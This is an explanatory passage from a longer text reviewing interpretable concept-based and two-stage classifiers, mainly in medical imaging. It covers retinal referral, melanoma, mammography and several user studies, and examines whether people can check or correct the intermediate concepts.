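Some medical systems produce an intermediate result that specialists can compare with the original image. *Clinically applicable deep learning for diagnosis and referral in retinal disease* (De Fauw, Ledsam and colleagues, 2018) describes an early example, which the AI company DeepMind developed with Moorfields Eye Hospital in London. One neural network maps the tissues in the eye, and a second uses the map to recommend how urgently the patient needs treatment. Experts can read the map, but nobody can follow how the second network turns it into a recommendation.

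### From scan to map to referral

The input is an optical coherence tomography (OCT) scan, a three-dimensional picture of the retina made with near-infrared light. The perception stage gives each point in the scan one of 15 labels for healthy tissue, signs of disease and flaws in the image. The program stage uses the labelled map to recommend urgent referral, semi-urgent referral, routine referral or observation only.

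Eye doctors labelled 877 scans by hand to train the first network. They coloured in only about three of the 128 slices in each scan, which took as much work as labelling 21 scans completely. The trained network then drew maps for 14,884 scans from 7,621 patients, and the second network was trained on those maps and the correct referrals. Training on referrals never altered the first network, so it could not have led that network to encode hidden information about the decision in the map.

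The researchers tested the system on 997 patients, using later medical records to establish the right referral for each. The system got 5.5% wrong. Working from the scans alone, the two best of eight experts got 6.7% and 6.8% wrong, which was not significantly worse than the system, while the other six did significantly worse. When the experts also had a photograph of the retina and the patient's notes, five of the eight performed about as well as the system. The system never recommended observation alone for a patient who needed urgent referral.

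An end-to-end network trained on the same 14,884 scans also had a 5.5% error rate. Drawing the map first did not reduce accuracy, but it required the 877 hand-labelled scans.

### A new scanner

The map was most useful when the researchers switched to another manufacturer's scanner and the error rate, measured on scans from 116 new patients, jumped to 46.6%. A specialist could see from the map that the first network had mistaken the sharper image for extra layers of retina. The system runs five separately trained versions of this network, and the strong disagreement among their maps of the new scans was another visible warning.

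Doctors then labelled parts of 152 scans from the new machine, and the researchers retrained only the first network. The error rate fell to 3.4% (4 of 116 patients). The second network needed no new training, because a label for fluid means the same thing whichever machine took the scan. An end-to-end network has no separate part to retrain in this way, but De Fauw and colleagues don't report how well one would have adapted to a similar amount of new data.

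This is also decent evidence that the labels represent what they name. If the second network had relied on quirks in the original maps, it would probably have done worse with maps from a retrained network.

### What a specialist can check in the map

A specialist can compare the map with the scan slice by slice. De Fauw and colleagues' viewer also shows the thickness and volume of each tissue, alongside the probabilities of various diagnoses. If a poor scan has produced an obviously wrong map, the specialist can ignore the recommendation.

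But the specialist can't see why a correct map leads to one referral and not another. The second network receives a grid of 300 × 350 × 43 labels, or about 4.5 million, and no table or short rule describes how it turns them into a recommendation. Five versions of this network each assess all five maps, and the system averages the 25 results, so someone who checks one map has checked a fifth of what went into the decision. Comparing the five maps is still worthwhile, since they differ most where the scan is ambiguous.

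Correcting the map would be laborious, because a mislabelled patch of fluid can extend through many slices. The researchers do not report testing whether such corrections improve the referral. They also acknowledge that one label per point may not be enough for other diseases. Glaucoma, for example, may require finer detail about the nerve fibre layer, which correcting the existing labels could not add.

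The experts in the study worked separately from the system. The results show how the two compare, but not whether seeing the map helps experts decide better or makes them trust the system more. De Fauw and colleagues left a clinical trial to future work.

### Skin lesions described in words

Text is much easier to correct than a three-dimensional map. *A Two-Step Concept-Based Approach for Enhanced Interpretability and Trust* (Patrício, Teixeira and Neves, 2024) presents a system that puts a written description between the image and the diagnosis. It distinguishes melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from ordinary moles in magnified photographs of the skin.

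A vision-language model compares the photograph with phrases about features such as colour, border and symmetry. The system puts the matching phrases into a prompt, which a language model uses to choose between the two diagnoses. A clinician who disagrees with "symmetrical" can change the word and run the prompt again.

However, some of the phrases are hard to check. In the example prompt, one lesion's border is "often blurry and irregular" and another lesion is "raised with possible central ulceration". These phrases describe what a type of lesion tends to look like. A clinician can see whether a particular lesion has an ulcer, but "possible central ulceration" fits the lesion either way.

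The researchers tested the method on three public image collections. The table gives balanced accuracy, which is the average of the percentages of melanomas and moles that a system classifies correctly. Guessing would score 50%. The systems in all but the first row use concepts from ExpLICD, a vision-language model adapted to skin images.

| Final step | PH2 | Derm7pt | HAM10000 |
|---|---|---|---|
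| Standard concept bottleneck model | 70.1% | 77.6% | 70.8% |
| Weighted sum of ExpLICD's concepts | 77.5% | 75.4% | 73.5% |
| MMed-Llama3, a medical language model | 78.1% | 78.6% | 76.0% |
| GPT-4 | 83.4% | 79.1% | 74.5% |
| Best language model with solved examples in the prompt | 85.1% | 79.8% | 75.0% |

Patrício and colleagues conclude that their method, without any training, outperforms concept bottleneck models. The final step needs no training, which makes it easy to add a concept or a diagnosis, but ExpLICD had already been trained on skin images. The advantage on Derm7pt is also doubtful. The concept bottleneck model correctly identified 69.3% of the melanomas and 89.5% of the moles in that dataset, which averages 79.4%, but the paper reports 77.6%. An average of 79.4% would put it level with the new method.

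The weighted sum is the more useful comparison because it is a final step that people can read. With ExpLICD's concepts, MMed-Llama3 beat it by only 0.6 to 3.2 percentage points. With concepts from another model, MONET, the weighted sum scored 84.1% on PH2, while the better of two language models scored 67.2%. An opaque final step therefore doesn't consistently improve accuracy. The system with the best result on HAM10000, 76.0%, still missed 34 of 100 melanomas.

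Adding solved examples to the prompt raises a different problem, because the photograph can then influence the decision without going through the new lesion's concepts. The system finds the training images that look most like the new one and gives the language model their descriptions and diagnoses. If the most similar image shows a melanoma, the language model may repeat that diagnosis. Correcting the new lesion's description would not remove that example from the prompt.

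### When every concept is correct

Patrício and colleagues simulated a clinician's corrections by replacing all the predicted concepts with human annotations. They used MONET for this test, so the starting scores are lower than those above.

| Language model | Images | Predicted concepts | Human annotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMed-Llama3 | PH2 | 64.3% | 75.3% |
| MMed-Llama3 | Derm7pt | 60.5% | 81.1% |
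| MMed-Llama3 | HAM10000 | 61.0% | 80.0% |
| Mistral | PH2 | 67.2% | 73.4% |
| Mistral | Derm7pt | 67.9% | 72.6% |
| Mistral | HAM10000 | 53.5% | 58.0% |

Accuracy improved every time, by 4.5 to 20.6 points. But each collection has its own list of annotated features, so the replacement may have changed which features the prompt mentioned as well as their values, and some of the gain could come from a better list.

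The last column shows how much accuracy depends on the final step. Given human annotations of the same HAM10000 images, one language model scored 80% and the other 58%. A clinician could therefore check every word of the description and still not know whether the diagnosis would be right.

The HAM10000 result probably also overstates how much corrections can help. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) is the source of the images, their division into training and test sets, and presumably the annotations. The dermatologists who made those annotations already knew each diagnosis and chose features to explain it. A clinician with a new patient would have to describe the lesion without knowing the diagnosis.

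Patrício and colleagues use the word "trust" in their title, but no clinicians took part in their experiments. They measured accuracy and assumed that a readable description would increase trust.

### A readable last step

Some medical systems make the last step readable too. Barnett, Schwartz and colleagues (2021), in *IAIA-BL*, predict whether a lump in a mammogram is malignant from its margin, or edge. A circumscribed margin is sharp, an indistinct one is blurred, and a spiculated one has spikes radiating from it. The network compares parts of the image with 11 stored examples of these margins and turns the similarities into three scores. A formula then combines the scores:

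$$m = -16\,c - 10\,i + 6\,s$$

$$p(\text{malignant}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(m - 155)/100}}$$

Here c, i and s are the scores for circumscribed, indistinct and spiculated margins. Suppose they are −12, −8 and −4. Then m = 192 + 80 − 24 = 248, and the probability of cancer is about 72%. If the circumscribed score were 10 points higher, m would be 88 and the probability about 34%. A reader can see how each score affects the result, which isn't possible with the retinal system or the language models.

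Correcting a score is harder, as it was with the bird concepts. A radiologist who sees a sharp edge knows that the margin is circumscribed, but not whether to enter −2 or 20.

A readable formula doesn't guarantee that the margin scores are based on the margins, either. Barnett and colleagues' first version looked accurate but relied on parts of the image unrelated to the margin. They had a radiologist mark the relevant areas on just 30 images and penalised the network for responding elsewhere. In the final version, 94% of the area that most influenced the margin scores lay within the lesion, compared with 51% for the earlier design they started from. Only 41% lay on the exact parts of the margin that the radiologist marked, up from 24%.

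The following results show how well the margin scores predict cancer. They are given as AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen malignant lump gets a higher score than a randomly chosen benign one.

| Who or what judged the lump | AUROC | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Formula based on margins | 0.84 | 0.74–0.94 |
| End-to-end network | 0.87 | 0.82–0.93 |
| Radiologists | 0.91 | 0.85–0.97 |

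With only 75 test images, the intervals overlap too much to tell whether the readable formula reduces accuracy. The radiologists had more information than the model, but they worked on ordinary monitors and don't normally estimate probabilities. The system also covers fewer than half of the 1,136 lumps in the original collection, because the researchers left out 620 whose margins were hidden or of a rarer type.

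Radiologists often disagree about margins. Earlier studies put their agreement with one another (Cohen's kappa) between 0.48 and 0.65. The model's agreement with the radiologist who labelled its data was higher, at 0.74. It may therefore have learned that person's habits, and another radiologist might dispute its scores.

Barnett and colleagues argue that a model's reasons matter because a probability alone rarely changes what doctors do. Doctors recommend a biopsy whenever the chance of cancer exceeds 2%, so estimates of 5% and 95% lead to the same action. The study did not test whether radiologists benefit from the reasons. A later version, *FPN-IAIA-BL* (Yang, Kishore and colleagues, 2024), lets users choose whether the stored examples show broad or fine detail.

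A system can display medical findings next to a diagnosis without basing the diagnosis on them. *MultiTask learning AI system to assist BCC diagnosis with dual explanation* (2026) describes a system for basal cell carcinoma, another skin cancer, in which one shared network predicts both the diagnosis and the visible signs of the disease. A dermatologist can check the signs and has reason to doubt the diagnosis if they are implausible. But correcting a sign can't change the diagnosis, because the network doesn't calculate the diagnosis from the signs.

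### What clinicians do with the findings

Chanda and colleagues did measure trust. Their network detects features that dermatologists use, such as black dots at the edge of a lesion, and the system diagnoses melanoma if it finds at least two melanoma features. This rule is even simpler than the mammogram formula. The system reached a balanced accuracy of 81%, compared with 80% for a network that predicted the diagnosis directly.

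The researchers asked 116 clinicians to diagnose lesions in three rounds. The clinicians worked first alone, then with the system's diagnosis, and finally with the diagnosis and the features it was based on.

| Help from the system | Clinicians' balanced accuracy | Agreement with the system when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.2% | not applicable |
| Diagnosis only | 72.3% | 63.0% |
| Diagnosis and features | 73.2% | 67.9% |

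Seeing the features increased clinicians' trust in the system by 17.5% and their confidence in their own diagnoses by 12.3%. But nearly all the improvement in accuracy came from seeing the system's diagnosis alone. The features added only 0.9 points, which was not statistically significant.

When clinicians saw the features, they followed wrong diagnoses slightly more often. That increase wasn't significant either, and the data are compatible with anything from a small decrease to a rise of 11 points. There is no sign that clinicians used the features to catch the system's mistakes. Their trust was also about the same whether the system reported high or low confidence, averaging 6.95 and 6.96 respectively on a ten-point scale.

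One reason may be that clinicians don't agree on the features themselves. On a scale from 0 to 1, the features two clinicians chose for the same lesion overlapped by an average of only 0.28, compared with 0.27 between the clinicians and the system. A clinician who disagreed with a listed feature might well have disagreed with a colleague too, so the disagreement was only weak evidence that the system had made a mistake.

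Clinicians who regularly discussed this kind of image with colleagues gained more from the features, while accuracy fell most among those who rarely examined skin this way. The feature names may not account for the whole rise in trust, because the round that included them also added outlines on the image and the system's confidence, and it always came last.

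## Whether people can use lists of named features: experiments with scene classifiers

Clinicians who saw the features behind a skin-cancer diagnosis did not catch more of the system's mistakes, possibly because people find it hard to check a list of features against a picture. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested how well 125 online participants could do this with lists of different lengths.

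### Checking a list against a photograph

The researchers studied an end-to-end network that sorts photographs into types of scene. To explain its answers, they fitted weighted sums of concepts that imitate its output. Their instructions to participants include this one:

$$\text{golf course} = 2.61\,\text{grass} - 1.94\,\text{building} + 1.85\,\text{sky} - 1.75\,\text{wall} + 1.03\,\text{person} - 0.87\,\text{road} + 3.71$$

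Each concept counts as 1 if it is in the photograph and 0 if it isn't. A photograph with only grass and sky scores 2.61 + 1.85 + 3.71 = 8.17 for "golf course". One with a building, sky, a person and a road scores 3.78 for "golf course" but 5.83 on a similar formula for "street", so a user would expect the network to answer "street".

Participants ticked the concepts they could see in each photograph while the page recalculated the scores for four types of scene. They then guessed which of the four the network had chosen. A fourth group saw ten example photographs for each type of scene instead of concepts.

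| Explanation | Participants | Median time per photograph | Concepts recognised | Network's answer predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 25 | 17.4 s | 71.7% ± 27.7 | 64.8% ± 23.9 |
| 16 concepts | 25 | 27.5 s | 61.0% ± 28.5 | 63.2% ± 26.9 |
| 32 concepts | 50 | 46.2 s | 56.8% ± 24.9 | 63.6% ± 22.2 |
| Example photographs | 25 | 11.6 s | not applicable | 60.0% ± 30.2 |

The figures after "±" are standard deviations. Participants with 32 concepts judged five photographs each instead of ten, because the full set took too long.

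"Concepts recognised" is recall, the share of the concepts in a photograph that participants ticked. Wrong ticks don't lower it, so someone who ticked every box would have scored 100%. Participants with longer lists also spent less time on each concept, about 1.4 seconds with 32 concepts and 2.2 seconds with eight.

For the three concept groups, the last column is based on the scene with the highest score given the boxes each participant ticked, not on what participants guessed. The researchers chose only photographs for which correct ticks would lead to the network's actual answer, so perfect ticking would have scored 100%. The missing 35 points or so come entirely from mistakes in recognising concepts. Random guessing would have scored 25%.

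Participants scored 4.8 points higher with eight concepts than with example photographs, but the concepts clearly took longer to use. If the standard deviations describe differences between participants, the 4.8-point difference has a standard error of about 7.7 points, so the experiment can't show whether the concepts helped.

The researchers then showed participants that longer formulas match the network more often, and asked which length they would prefer. Formulas with 8 concepts got 28% of the votes, 16 got 33%, 32 got 21% and 64 got 6%. That leaves 12% for the shortest option, 4 concepts.

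Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using no more than 32 concepts. The limit reflects participants' preferences rather than a sudden drop in performance. Recall had already fallen by 11 points at 16 concepts, and nobody tried the ticking task with 64. Even so, the 112 concepts that concept bottleneck models use for birds are far more than most participants wanted. The leaf tree's three traits are well within the limit.

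The participants were lay people, and the researchers note that developers might accept longer explanations. The explanations were weighted sums, in which every concept can shift the score, whereas a short rule may need only one or two concepts. The participants were also not debugging, and they had no faulty explanation to find because the researchers had left out every photograph on which the formula and the network disagreed.

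The task also differs from inspecting a two-stage classifier, where a network fills in the boxes and the user only has to verify them. Verifying may be easier than starting from a blank list, but people may also accept the network's answers without verifying them.

### Concepts that are harder to learn than the answer

Ramaswamy and colleagues also raise a problem for the perception stage. Explaining "bathroom" by "bathtub" makes most sense if a network can learn to recognise bathtubs more easily than bathrooms. To test whether concepts are easier to learn, they trained a simple classifier for each one, using features from a pretrained network, and compared the results with how well networks recognise the scenes and bird species themselves. They used normalised average precision, which is high when a classifier ranks images that contain its target above images that don't, and is adjusted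 for how common each target is.

| Images | Median score for concepts | Median score for classes |
|---|---|---|
| Scenes | 7.6% | 37.5% |
| Birds | 2.3% | 65.9% |

The scene "bathroom" scored 43.3%, and all five main concepts in its explanation scored lower, from 39.9% for "toilet" down to 11.1% for "bathtub" and 9.6% for "screen door". The main concepts for "kitchen" also all scored lower than the scene itself. Each of the ten scenes examined had at least one main concept that was harder to learn than the scene.

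The split design assumes that a network recognises the concepts first. If bathrooms are easier to recognise than bathtubs, a network may learn to recognise the room and then report the objects that such rooms usually contain. The trace would show the bathtub leading to "bathroom", even though the network had inferred the bathtub from the room. The experiments that limited bird concepts to small patches of the image found signs of this. A program that depends on poorly recognised concepts may also be less accurate than a network that predicts the class directly.

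The gap in the table probably overstates the problem. The networks were fully trained to recognise the classes, while each concept got only a simple classifier on borrowed features. The normalisation also treats every bird concept as if it appeared in only one image in 200, as each species does. Suppose a classifier finds every white throat and wrongly flags 3% of the other birds. If 37% of birds have white throats, 95% of the flagged birds really have one. If only one bird in 200 had a white throat, about one in seven of the flagged birds would. Koh and colleagues' network, which was trained directly on these concepts, got only about 3% of them wrong, though it may have done so partly by recognising the species.

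### Visible weights and hotel reviews

People often assume that weighted sums are readable. Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, using 173 participants and two models that classify hotel reviews as genuine or fake. One model was a weighted sum of the words in the review, and the other was BERT, a neural language model. Both were right almost 90% of the time, whereas people are right about 60% of the time.

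Participants guessed what the model would answer, then edited the review to make the model less confident. In training rounds, some participants saw words highlighted according to each word's weight, but only after guessing. Nobody saw highlights in test rounds.

Seeing the weights did not help people predict the weighted sum. They were right 54.5% of the time, compared with 53.1% for people who had never seen the weights and 50% for random guessing. The weights did help with editing. While the highlights were visible, people reversed the model's answer in 36.7% of reviews, compared with 8.2% without them. In the test rounds the two rates were almost equal (16.0% and 15.0%), but people who had seen the weights still lowered the model's confidence more, by 8.9 points compared with 5.9. The researchers call this difference significant, although their 95% confidence interval runs from −0.2 to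 6.0.

People therefore used the weights well while they could see them, and seem to have carried a little of what they learned into later rounds. That was not enough to predict the model's answers, perhaps because a review contains many words with small weights, whose effects are hard to add up mentally. The words were also not concepts like those used for leaves or birds, since a fake review may contain "my" and "family" for no reason that a reader would think of.

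The most useful explanation was for BERT, the opaque model. Arora and colleagues trained a weighted sum to imitate BERT and listed the 20 words that counted most toward each answer. People who saw this list, along with highlights from the same weighted sum, reversed BERT's answer in 31.6% of test reviews, compared with 12.4% for people who saw no explanation. A short list of features can evidently help people manipulate an end-to-end network too, even if the list only approximates what the network does.

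### Letting people change the concepts

Koh and colleagues simulated a user who always knows the correct value of a concept. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) instead studied 104 people playing blackjack and 12 people with expertise in dermatology.

The blackjack model predicted concepts such as the total of the player's cards, then suggested a move. With an accurate model, players who saw the concepts chose the best move 91.0% of the time, compared with 84.6% for those who saw only the suggestion. With a less accurate model, the figures were 81.4% and 78.1%. Letting players change the concepts brought no further significant gain, and only 23 of the 52 players who could change them did so. With about 13 players in each group, the study could easily have missed a modest effect.

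The dermatology experts' changes generally brought the concepts closer to the recorded labels but did not make the model's diagnoses more accurate. Only 14 of their 93 changes altered its diagnosis. The experts made some of the changes to see how the model would react, not as corrections.

In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test with 705 participants. The two tasks were deciding whether emails were fraudulent and telling two species of sparrow apart. The models used only six concepts, such as "time pressure" for emails and "striped chest" for birds. Each participant judged ten items, two of which the model had classified wrongly.

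| What participants saw from the model | Emails judged correctly | Sparrows judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 76% | 73% |
| Its answer | 81% | 79% |
| Its answer and the concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Its answer and concepts they could change | 83% | 83% |

The concepts did not significantly improve overall accuracy on either task compared with seeing the model's answer alone. They did help with the emails that the model got wrong. People who saw only the model's answer judged 55% of these emails correctly, and people who also saw the concepts judged 68% correctly (p = 0.047). But people with no help did about as well as those who saw the concepts. The concepts seem to have made people less likely to be misled by the model, but no better at spotting fraud.

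This benefit was also inconsistent. People who could change the email concepts did not do significantly better on the model's mistakes than people who saw only its answer. Neither concept group did significantly better than the answer-only group on the model's mistakes about sparrows.

Participants were more likely to change a wrong concept than a correct one. On sparrows, they changed 33% of the wrong concepts and 5% of the correct ones. On emails, the figures were 22% and 9%. They still left at least two thirds of the wrong concepts unchanged, and over a third of the people who could change concepts never did.

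When Bogani and colleagues excluded the people who never changed a sparrow concept, the rest scored 86%, significantly above the 79% for people who saw only the answer (p = 0.049). This comparison favours the concepts because it removes the least active people from only one group. The researchers reply that the same exclusion did not significantly help on emails, so motivation is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

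They suggest that changing concepts worked better on sparrows because a striped chest is easier to judge than an email's "operational tone". When two of the researchers labelled the items separately, they agreed on 90% of the bird concepts and 74% of the email concepts.

A simpler reason may be that correcting the concepts could raise accuracy more on sparrows than on emails. With the recorded concepts, the formula classified all 59 test birds correctly, compared with 81.4% with the model's predicted concepts. The perfect score is partly due to the data, which record the same concepts for every bird of a species. On emails, using the recorded concepts raised accuracy only from 92.3% to about 93%, so correcting every concept would seldom have changed a wrong answer into a right one.

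The boxes also left out how strongly the model had detected each concept. They showed only whether it was present or absent, but the formula used a score for detection strength. Two items with identical boxes could therefore get different answers, and the instructions had to warn participants about this.

### Finding faults in the system

Marra and colleagues list three uses for explanations: diagnosing a system's failures, improving the system, and knowing when to rely on it. The experiments with emails, sparrows and blackjack mainly test the third use. A participant who overrules one wrong answer may not know what is wrong with the classifier.

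*Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) comes closer to testing whether people can find a model's faults. It describes six sessions in which computer science graduate students looked through a model's concepts and marked those it shouldn't be using. One of the datasets was Waterbirds, in which the background is a misleading clue to the type of bird. Six sessions with technically trained volunteers can show that the procedure is workable, but not how well most users would do.

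No published experiment seems to have compared how well people find faults in a two-stage classifier and in a separately trained end-to-end network. Bogani and colleagues' answer-only group is only a partial substitute, because those participants saw answers from the same concept-based model with the concepts hidden. A real end-to-end network might be more accurate and would make different mistakes. In the comparison of modular networks with other systems on rendered scenes, evaluators predicted whether an answer would be right, which doesn't require finding the cause of an error.

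A fair experiment would plant the same known fault, such as a reliance on backgrounds, in a split classifier and an end-to-end network, then count how many people using each one identify it. The people with the end-to-end network would also need the usual tools for inspecting it, such as example images and maps of the pixels that influenced an answer. Otherwise, people with the split classifier might do better mainly because they had an explanation and the others had none.

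### Language models as stand-in participants

Human experiments are expensive. Ramaswamy and colleagues spent about 800 dollars on 125 people, and Arora and colleagues spent about 4,000 dollars on 173. *ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) used language models in place of people and ran 24,560 variations of its main experiment for about seven dollars.

A language model reads a description of a text classifier's task and, in some versions, a list of the concepts that matter for each class. In most versions, it then sees example texts with the classifier's answers. Finally, it predicts the classifier's answers to new texts, without explanations. If a set of concepts improves these predictions, the researchers consider it more useful.

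When GPT-4o-mini stood in for people, explanations made no measurable difference if the classes had their real names. A language model can predict whether a classifier will label a biography "surgeon" by reading the biography and working out the profession. The explanations helped only when the researchers replaced the names with labels such as "Class_0". The same method of extracting concepts ranked first with three different language models, but Poché and colleagues acknowledge they have no proof that people would produce the same ranking.

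*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with the same lead author, found problems with both versions of the test. The researchers gave language models only the task and the real class names, and the models still predicted more than 70% of the classifier's answers on several datasets. The classifier had got half of the test texts wrong, so always giving the true answer would have predicted only 50% of its answers. The language models must have made many of the same mistakes as the classifier without any information about how it worked.

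Hiding the class names created another shortcut. Poché and colleagues tried an "explanation" whose only concepts were the class names, such as "surgeon" for Class_0. It beat every real method, although it contains no information about how the classifier recognises a surgeon. They recommend including it in every such test and crediting a method only if it does better.

Even with that safeguard, these tests leave out many of the problems people had. The stand-ins received short lists of concepts as text, so they did not have to find a bathtub in a photograph. They also could not lose interest and leave a wrong box unchanged.
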